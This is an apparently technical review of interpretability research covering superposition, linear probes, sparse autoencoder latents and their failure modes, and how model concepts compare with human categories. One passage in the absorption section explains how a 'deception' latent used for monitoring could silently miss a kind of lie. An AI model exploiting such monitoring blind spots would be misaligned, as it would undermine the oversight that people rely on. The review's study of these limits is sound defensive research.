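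*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature back. The first doesn't guarantee the second, and even when both hold, the best probe for a feature may not point in the feature's direction.

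Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe along the cat direction reads 0.6 for a happy text with no cats. The probe (1, −0.75) reads 1 for "cat" and, because it is at right angles to the happy direction, 0 for "happy". But this probe works poorly for changing the model, because adding it to the activations has the same effect as raising "cat" by 1.56 and lowering "happy" by 0.94.

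### Why rare features can share dimensions

A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

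Superposition causes interference. A probe along one feature's direction also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction isn't at right angles to it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why superposition can be worthwhile despite the errors it causes, using an example of two features that share a single number. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so a positive number means the first is active and a negative number means the second is. The method fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each is independently active in 1% of inputs, they cancel out in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. If the model stored only one feature, it would miss the other in 1 of every 100.

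The decoder has to be nonlinear, because it must treat negative numbers as zero when recovering the first feature. The best linear decoder explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is active and a probe for another responds slightly. In simultaneous interference, both features are active and interfere with each other. As the probability *p* that each feature is active falls, the first kind becomes rarer in proportion to *p* and the second in proportion to *p*². Networks seem to tolerate the first kind and avoid the second, so features that never occur together are especially good candidates for superposition.

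### A dog in a car

Suppose a vision model has features for dogs, cats, trees, cars and boats, arranged in that order around a pentagon. Their directions have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart in a plane. Neighboring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and non-neighboring directions have one of −0.81. Reading along the dog direction therefore gives 1 for a dog, 0.31 for a cat or a boat, and −0.81 for a tree or a car. The model can remove the readings for the other objects by subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero, but this also reduces the reading for a dog to 0.69.

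Now people label pictures "pet" when they contain a dog or a cat. A researcher collects equal numbers of pictures of each of the five things, one thing per picture, and takes the average activations for pets minus the average for everything else. This difference-of-means probe points halfway between the dog and cat directions. Scaled to length 1, it gives these readings:

| Picture | Label | Probe reading |
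|---|---|---|
| Dog | Pet | 0.81 |
| Cat | Pet | 0.81 |
| Tree | No pet | −0.31 |
| Car | No pet | −1.00 |
| Boat | No pet | −0.31 |
| None of the five | No pet | 0.00 |
| Dog in a car | Pet | −0.19 |

A threshold of about 0.13, halfway between the two groups' average readings, classifies every training picture correctly. No feature lies along the probe's direction, though the researcher might reasonably claim to have found a "pet direction". The probe also misses the dog in the car, because the car contributes −1.00 and outweighs the dog's 0.81.

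Lowering the threshold would detect the dog in the car but would also flag pictures with none of the five things. No other linear probe in this plane can fix the problem. The dog and car directions add up to 0.62 times the boat direction, so a linear probe that flags their sum but not an empty picture must also flag a boat, which lies farther along the same line.

A nonlinear decoder can do better if every feature is either off or fully on, since the vector for a dog in a car is shorter than the one for a boat. But if the boat feature can also be partly active, the two pictures can produce identical activations, so no decoder can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues give a similar case with three features 120 degrees apart. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

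A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so its features can be much closer to right angles than these five, but the small overlaps still add up when many features are active. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions linear probes need grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, it grows only in proportion to the number of active features. In both cases, the total number of features can be exponentially larger than the number of dimensions. These results apply to the best possible arrangement of features, which training may not produce.

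### Interference that helps

The original toy models mostly used features that were active independently of one another, and in that setting interference is noise that the network must filter out. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that interference can help when features tend to occur together. In this study, networks learned to compress a record of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their directions overlap, each word helps the network reconstruct the other.

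With only 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers penalized large weights, as developers often do when training language models. This kind of overlap should make a probe's mistakes harder to notice. A probe for December that also responds to Christmas will usually look right, but it will be wrong when a text mentions Christmas and not December.

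Evidence for superposition in full-sized language models is less direct. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things doesn't prove superposition, because two features at right angles to each other both affect a neuron if their directions lie at 45 degrees to it. Shi and colleagues add that such neurons also appear in networks with more than enough neurons for their features. They describe a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues in which three neurons together identified a compound word almost perfectly, although each one also responded to unrelated phrases. Superposition would explain this result, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't try to show that the model had more features than neurons.

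### Circles and curved surfaces

Some concepts need more than one direction. Days of the week form a cycle, and Engels and colleagues found that several language models represent them in a circle, which takes two dimensions. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the position in the circle's plane from one input to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. GPT-2-small also had clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't show that the model can use it.

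Seeing the months arranged in a circle is also not enough to tell whether a network has one cyclical concept or twelve overlapping ones. Prieto and colleagues' networks produced such a circle even though each month was a separate feature by construction. Neighboring months tend to appear in the same passages, so the networks placed them close together when compressing the features.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is, loosely, a smooth curve or surface. They found curved arrangements for days, years, ages, temperatures and colors. Colors lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. Gradually moving the activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly.

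They then asked how SAEs represent these shapes. An SAE latent is a single direction, so covering a curve takes several. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape.
- Shattering: separate latents each cover their own stretch of it.
- Dilution: many overlapping latents cover it redundantly.

They trained five types of SAE in two sizes and at three levels of sparsity. On average, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents, even well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. They concluded that current SAEs dilute these concepts. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the decade and others that responded to the last digit. A researcher who examined a last-digit latent might report that the model groups 1974 with 1984 and 1994, when that latent is only one of several the SAE uses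 to represent the timeline.

The latents that make up a shape can sometimes be regrouped, because they tend to activate together or exclude one another even when they point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues used these patterns, without any labels, to recover groups for temperature, color and political bias, as well as one they hadn't been looking for, which tracked the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups. They also say that the word "manifold" is partly aspirational, since nobody has shown that the activations meet the mathematical definition.

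A yes-or-no label splits a curved concept into parts, and some splits are harder for a probe to detect than others. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of cases. They prove that one linear boundary can separate a finite set of cases from the rest only if no weighted average of the cases inside equals a weighted average of those outside. On a circle of days, one boundary can separate "weekend" because Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but it cannot separate "days the pool is open" if those days are Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Three boundaries together could. A linear probe for pool days could therefore score poorly even if the model represents every day perfectly.

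### Hard to read or foreign?

Superposition describes how a network stores its features, whatever they represent, so these results don't show that models use alien concepts. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allowed for features that people don't understand, such as a chemical structure discovered by a protein-folding model, but the same mathematics applies to familiar features such as dogs and cars.

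The pet probe had two problems, and only one came from superposition. If the model had five dimensions, with every feature at right angles to the others, a probe that adds the dog and cat readings would give at least 1 for every pet and 0 for everything else. It would classify dogs in cars correctly, so superposition caused the missed dog. But this probe still wouldn't point along any feature, because the model has no feature for pets, and extra dimensions wouldn't change that.

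If the model uses familiar concepts and the only problem is that their directions overlap, a probe's errors should be concentrated in cases where several features are active at once. There should be fewer errors in a wider layer that stores the same features, and a good nonlinear decoder should recover the human label. If the model's concepts differ from human ones, errors should remain even when only one feature is active. The invented threat detector would still flag violent jokes if "violent words" had its own dimension. Separating the features perfectly would make this mismatch easier to see, because the separated features would match no human label. The decoder test would need a control like Hewitt and Liang's, because a powerful decoder can learn the label even if the model doesn't represent it.

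Two networks can have the same features and still look different because they store them differently. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived what standard similarity scores should be for two networks that have identical features but arrange them at random. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, their formula gives about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Two networks that share only some of their features can score higher if they compress their features less. Liu and colleagues suggest this could help explain why larger models look more alike.

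*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) reports the effect in pairs of trained toy networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks compressed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Comparing SAE latents instead of neurons sharply raised the similarity between networks with 16 or 32 neurons. It lowered the similarity between those with 8, possibly because the two had kept different features. This would be expected if disentangling removes differences in how features are stored but not in which features are stored.

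Liu and colleagues found a similar increase for most of the pairs of pretrained vision models they compared. This is weaker evidence, because they trained the SAEs for each pair jointly, in part to reconstruct one model's activations from the other model's latents. Some of the extra similarity may come from that training. Even a perfect match between two networks would not show that their features match human concepts, since both networks could have learned the same non-human concepts.

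The unit that responds to cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies could be storing three features together or representing one concept that people lack. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set of inputs that activates a neuron is itself a concept, so whether the neuron seems to mix several concepts depends on human vocabulary. If the unit stores three features, researchers should be able to change the model's response to cats without affecting its response to cars. If it represents one concept, later layers should use its activity in the same way whichever of the three activated it.

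## Do sparse autoencoders recover the model's own concepts?

A linear probe is trained on human labels, so it can detect only concepts that someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo superposition using only the model's activations, and researchers label its latents only after training, to interpret them. If the latents matched the features that the model computes with, researchers could use them to identify the model's concepts and check which human concepts are among them.

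### How the training works

An SAE takes an activation vector *x* from one layer of the model. Its encoder turns *x* into a list of numbers *f*, one for each latent in the dictionary:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

Each row of *W*ₑ works like a small probe with its own weights and constant. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero. In the simplest version, called ReLU, it removes the negative ones. In the TopK version, it keeps only the *k* largest. The decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each latent's direction by that latent's strength and adding everything up:

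*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce a loss:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using too many latents, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight. A TopK SAE doesn't need the penalty because *k* already limits how many latents are active.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of the small language model GPT-2. The largest SAE used about 44 latents at a time, and its average error was less than half that of the smallest.

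Sparsity makes the latents easier to interpret, but it can also lead an SAE to learn features that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along two directions at right angles, and a blue square produces the vector (3, 4). An SAE with one latent for each feature rebuilds the vector perfectly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. An SAE with a single "blue square" latent in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it perfectly, with a strength of only 5. The sparsity penalty grows with total strength, so it favors the second SAE, even though the model has no feature for blue squares. Leask and colleagues make the same point with three colors and three shapes. Six latents are enough to describe every combination, but an SAE with room for nine can give each combination its own latent and activate one at a time instead of two.

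### How latents get their names

A trained latent is only a direction and a rule for when it is active. To name it, researchers collect passages that activate it and ask a language model to explain what the passages have in common. Another language model can then test the explanation. In a test called fuzzing, researchers give this second model passages with some words marked, and it predicts from the explanation alone whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent.

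*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) showed that a good score on this test is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept. The researchers took Pythia language models, replaced the learned weights with random numbers, and trained SAEs on the randomized models. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, explanations of these SAEs' latents scored about as well as explanations of latents from the trained model. The test itself still worked, since scores fell to near chance when the researchers fed the model fresh random noise in place of each word.

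A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns the same word into similar activations. An SAE can therefore find a latent for the word "Tuesday", and a language model can easily name it. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomized networks mostly responded to one or a few words, regardless of layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. So SAEs find something different in a trained model, but the usual score doesn't measure that difference. The gap in scores between trained and randomized networks was larger for small models.

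### The word "short"

A feature's name can fit all the examples and still be wrong about cases nobody checked. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for such cases using the first letter of a word, a concept with a clear right answer. The experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B, which can name the first letter when asked.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of S-words it detects with the share of its detections that are correct, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short". Instead, latent 1085 activated, which responded to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

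The model could still identify S as the first letter of "short", so Chanin and colleagues tested where this information was. Deleting latent 1085 affected the model's choice of letter far more than deleting any other latent. But once they removed the part of 1085 that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect. That part was only about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

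Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and attribute it to training SAEs to be sparse. Because "short" always starts with S, an SAE can include the S information in the "short" latent and use one latent instead of two. They reproduced the effect in a toy dataset with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent switched off whenever the specific feature was present.

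"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds trained by other researchers. Absorption was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer latents at a time. Splitting, a related effect, is easier to deal with. In one SAE, "starts with L" was split between an uppercase and a lowercase latent, which together still covered the concept.

Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. A latent named "deception" could activate on nearly every lie in a test set but miss one particular kind because a more specific latent had absorbed it. Reading the passages that activate the "deception" latent wouldn't reveal the gap, since the missed lies wouldn't be among them.

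Zhang and colleagues later found that in nearly every case of absorption they examined, the latent that took over overlapped with the one it took over from, but wasn't a narrower version of it. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, the best latent for S responded roughly to "s near the start" and missed 682 words or word fragments that begin with S. Of these, 306 activated a latent for "st", which also responded to "estanding". The SAE may therefore never have had a latent for "starts with S", only several that happened to cover most of the S-words between them.

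### Different dictionaries from the same model

If SAEs recover a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoder weights and comparing decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

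The two SAEs for a small Pythia model had about 33,000 latents each and shared 42% of them. The two for Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 each and shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents had good explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest available partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So any single SAE probably misses many interpretable latents.

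The model could still have definite features. If it has far more features than the SAE has latents, each SAE might find a different selection of real ones. Some features may also be curves, like the calendar years discussed earlier, and different SAEs could divide the same curve at different points. But Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with more latents agreed *less*, whereas one might expect them to share more features because they have room for more. Longer training and the older ReLU design both increased agreement. Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

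Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes to test whether any SAE finds what they call canonical units, a list of features that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into simpler features). To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents.

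One way to test whether an SAE's latents are atomic is to train a second SAE on their directions. In one experiment, this "meta-SAE" represented each latent as a combination of about four simpler ones. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the names of the simpler latents, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time.

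The breakdown was incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The model might also still have an Einstein feature. Its direction could overlap with the one for "scientist" because the two concepts often appear together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, and the meta-SAE would then list "scientist" as part of the Einstein feature.

### A theory of atomic features

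Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can vary this much even if the model has one fixed set of features. Their postulate makes the linear representation hypothesis precise. The activation vector is still a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, but there is a fixed list of *M* directions, no strength is negative, and at most *K* strengths are above zero for any input. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to 2*K* directions comes close to canceling out, so two different sets of active features can't produce the same vector. The previous section's pentagon of five animals and objects fails this condition, because a dog in a car gives the same vector as a faint boat.

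By the uniqueness theorem, no other dictionary can describe the inputs as efficiently if they are varied enough. Another dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly must use at least *K* features for some vectors. If it has fewer than *M* directions, it must use at least 2*K* features for some vectors. If it has exactly *M* directions and never uses more than *K* features at a time, it is the original dictionary in a different order.

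One "blue square" latent could replace the model's two features only because the strengths of "blue" and "square" were always in the ratio of 3 to 4. If the ratio varies, no single direction can reproduce every blue square. The theorem requires this kind of variation, so the example does not contradict it.

Real SAEs are too small to hold every feature, reproduce the activations only approximately, and see a limited collection of text. The recovery principle is a second theorem that covers this case. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares over all features except the *m* most common. A good dictionary with *m* latents recovers feature *i* whenever

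*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*),

where *C* is a constant that doesn't depend on *m*. Larger dictionaries leave a smaller sum in the tail, so they recover more features, beginning with the most common. The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the right number of latents at a time and that features don't always occur together. (A separate theorem covers features that occur only when a more general one does.)

The guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of *m*, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

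The theory makes three predictions that researchers can test without knowing the true features:

- Many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
- SAEs trained on different data should share the latents for features that are common in both datasets.
- Large enough SAEs should recover both general features and their more specific versions.

The last prediction seems to conflict with absorption. Peng and colleagues use a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat", to explain the conflict. An SAE with only one latent for the family learns roughly "pet". With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent responds to all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately. A general feature should therefore disappear and then return as the dictionary grows.

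### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They counted two latents as matching if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 72.6% of latents for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they instead compared which texts activated the latents, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

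To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs on different collections of text, such as one based on Wikipedia and one without it. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26–59% of their latents. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most. Usually none of these directions matched between collections, and at most 15% did.

They also found that general features sometimes disappeared and returned. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" was active on inputs beginning with certain pairs of letters.

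| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the general feature. However, the largest SAE could also use 128 latents at a time, compared with 32 for the smaller two. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 as well, the dip disappeared. This suggests that absorption comes mostly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. The two studies differ on whether a larger dictionary helps.

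The 70% figure is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 30% than it looks. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. A model could have a core of common features that every SAE finds and a much larger number of rare ones that only some SAEs find. Peng and colleagues' test was also easier to pass, because it compared only the decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. In Paulo and Belrose's results, the most frequently active latents generally appeared in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, as the recovery principle predicts. However, many fairly common latents were also unshared.

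Peng and colleagues tested only embedding models, and they suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. A comparison with randomized networks would also help. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that some of what an SAE finds comes from the text, and latents that just detect common words could be stable across dictionaries even if the model had learned nothing.

Even if the theory is right, stable features need not match human concepts, because the postulate doesn't refer to people. If a model has a feature for violent words and none for threats, as in the invented example, a perfect SAE would recover "violent words" every time. Peng and colleagues suggest that people and AI models may be under the same pressure to describe the world with few concepts at a time, which would explain why so many latents are easy to name. They found about 11,000 closely matching latents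 between the largest SAEs of their two embedding models, or roughly 8% of each dictionary. These included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and a genus of milkvetch plants. But both models learned from human writing, which could explain the matches.

### How well do latents match human labels?

First letters provide a strict test because the human concept is exact. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 Gemma-2-2B SAEs for the narrowest latent active on at least 70% of the words or fragments that begin with each letter. Only 5% of these latents came close to matching the letter. The one for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter starts a later part of the name. A description of that latent scored 0.93 on held-out examples but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, so the description would have passed an ordinary check.

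The relations between concepts also differed from what people would expect. Every word that begins with "tw" begins with "t", but the latent for "tw" could fall within the latent for "w". The days of the week had their own latents, which mostly lay outside the one for "time". But many of the relations that Zhang and colleagues found by starting from the latents made sense to people. When one latent's range fell mostly within that of another fairly specific latent, the second represented a broader category that included the first in 70% of cases. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN fell under one for news media. The SAEs seem to contain many recognizable categories but to arrange them differently than people do.

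In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for images. They trained SAEs on CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and on DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. People had labeled photographs of birds with 312 attributes, such as the color of the legs or the pattern on the breast. The researchers looked for the single latent that best matched each attribute's labels, and then for a group of up to three latents, counting the group as active when any one of them was.

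The groups consistently matched human concepts better than single latents did, which fits the idea that SAEs split those concepts into parts. But joining latents with "or" undoes only some of these splits. It can rebuild "red" from latents for several shades, but not "striped belly" from one latent for stripes and another for bellies, because the combination would also fire on a striped wing.

A latent could still match the labels because of a confound, so Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird and leave everything else alone. After checking the results, they had 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of ordinary scenes with and without one kind of object. A latent that represents spots should switch on when a plain breast becomes spotted. For TopK SAEs trained on the CLIP data for birds, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048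 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that happens to fit the labels. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, whereas Peng and colleagues recommend larger ones. The recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Klotz and colleagues mostly kept the number of active latents at 32 as the dictionaries grew, and Peng and colleagues think that number should rise.

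In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents for images form sensible hierarchies. They connected two latents when the more specific one was rarely active without the more general one. Many of the results were reasonable. For example, a latent for birds had one for chickens below it, which in turn had latents for roosters, hens and eggs below it. The bird group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Five of the six SAE designs produced hierarchies of mostly two levels, and one of those five produced none for CLIP.

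They also found a milder form of absorption. Even when the general latent stayed on, it often weakened as the specific one strengthened. A latent's strength is therefore a risky measure of how much of a concept is present. For example, a very clear picture of a rooster might produce a weaker "bird" reading than a blurry one.

One group in an SAE for CLIP contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the word "pool" in the captions that CLIP learned from. People use the same word for a swimming pool and a game but don't think of them as the same kind of thing. Training on human language had given the model a category that has an English name but doesn't match any human concept.

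### Latents as probes

Researchers can also use SAE latents to build probes. Such a probe learns weights for a few latents instead of for every activation, so people can see what it relies on. If the latents correspond to real concepts, the probe might also need fewer examples and be less likely to pick up confounds.

So far, SAE latents have brought little improvement in accuracy over linear probes. In Chanin and colleagues' study, no SAE had latents that identified first letters as well as a linear probe. SAEs with few active latents missed many words, and those with many active latents responded to too many of the wrong ones. In Klotz and colleagues' study, the matched latents remained well below a linear probe on the bird attributes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on a large collection of tasks, including ones with few examples, unbalanced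 classes or incorrect labels, where a ready-made list of concepts should have helped most. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't reliably improve the results.

These comparisons favor the plain probe, because it learns directly from the human labels it is later scored on. If a model's concept differs from the human one, a latent that faithfully represents the model's concept should differ from the labels too. A low score can therefore mean either that the SAE failed or that the model groups cases differently from people.

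For first letters, the evidence suggests that the failure is in the SAE rather than the model. The "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", even though the model names the right letter, a linear probe finds the information, and the deletion test shows that the model uses it. A similar test for deception would require knowing what the model treats as deceptive, which is much harder to establish than how it spells a word. For a concept that people can already label, a plain probe is usually the better detector. SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for.

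## How closely do the concepts of trained models resemble human ones?

Probes and SAE latents provide evidence about one concept at a time. For a broader comparison, researchers record how people group a large collection of ordinary things and check whether a model groups them the same way. Much of the human data comes from experiments in the 1970s, in which Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists asked people how typical various items were of a category. People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider robins more typical.

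### Birds and typical birds

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested whether more than 40 language models share these categories. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from three of the 1970s studies. For each model, they sorted the items' vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match.

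Every model beat chance. The average score was about 0.45 for vectors from the input layer, where a word's vector is the same in every context, and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Model size mattered little. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating some models a hundred times larger. Simple word vectors that predate modern language models came close. A model can apparently learn roughly how to tell "furniture" from "clothing" just from which words tend to occur together.

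Models did less well at matching human judgments of typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's vector was to the vector for its category's name, then compared that ranking with people's. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Most models scored below 0.2, and BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best usually matched human typicality less well than the input layer did. In the human data, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash isn't. A model can group both with the fruits even if its vector for "orange" is no closer to "fruit" than its vector for "squash" is.

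The models may still capture typicality despite this result. The vector for "bird" has other uses, such as predicting which words come next, and a model might compute typicality only when a question requires it. Shani and colleagues compared vectors rather than answers, so they had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

They draw a further conclusion, that models compress the world more efficiently than people do. Their score for a set of categories is

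bits that the category reveals about the item + average squared distance from the item to its category's center,

where lower is better. The models' clusters beat the human categories every time. But the comparison favors the models, because the clustering algorithm chooses groups that keep those distances small, while the people who rated the items had never seen the vectors.

### Is a yellow shovel still a shovel?

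A vector mixes many features, so the SAE latents behind it might have a more human structure. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) repeated the comparison with latents. They listed the latents that each word activated and defined the similarity of two words as the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If "robin" activates 60 latents, "bird" activates 50, and 22 are on both lists, the lists contain 88 different latents and the similarity is 22/88 = 0.25.

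The latents were no closer to human concepts than the vectors. In the main experiments, on a small Gemma 3 model, the latents' best agreement with human categories was lower than that of ordinary vectors, and their correlation with typicality was around zero for most categories. The latents' rankings resembled those from the model's own vectors more than they resembled people's.

Bolik and colleagues then tested how adjectives before a noun change the noun's latents. They wrote 200 sequences that put up to five adjectives before a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun itself. Typically 20–60% of the noun's original latents switched off, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The loss grew with each adjective and was often larger in later layers.

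Some of this loss may not be serious. A latent counts as lost even if it was barely active before and falls just below its threshold. Among lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer, about 80% were close to zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of lost latents had been active earlier in the model's processing of the phrase, so the model may already have used the information. Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss. Bolik and colleagues found that SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost latents at similar rates.

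Human concepts don't always combine by simple addition either. A wooden spoon is usually bigger than a metal one, so "wooden" changes the size people expect as well as the material. Some of the changes in which latents are active might reflect adjustments of this kind. Still, anyone who treats active latents as the concepts a model is applying would have to explain why adding "yellow" turns off a fifth or more of the latents that were active for "shovel".

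### Why other studies find close agreement

Some researchers have concluded that the resemblance is much closer. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used an odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects from language models, some of which also process images. They then looked for a small set of dimensions on which the objects' scores would predict these choices. The 66 dimensions they found were interpretable, and the objects formed clusters similar to those found in people. The dimensions also matched activity patterns in several regions of the human brain. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical" to human ones but share fundamental similarities.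 According to Xinhua (2025), the models that process images agreed with people's choices more than the others did.

These findings are compatible with those of Shani and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Du and colleagues analyzed the choices models made when asked, while Shani and colleagues analyzed the vectors for words. The tasks also differ in how fine a distinction they require. Three objects picked at random from 1,854 will often differ obviously, as two tools and an animal do, so choosing between them mostly tests broad categories, on which Shani and colleagues also found agreement. Typicality depends on differences within one category. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the representations models form while inferring a concept from their prompt predict human judgments well, which is another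 reason to expect better results from richer tasks.

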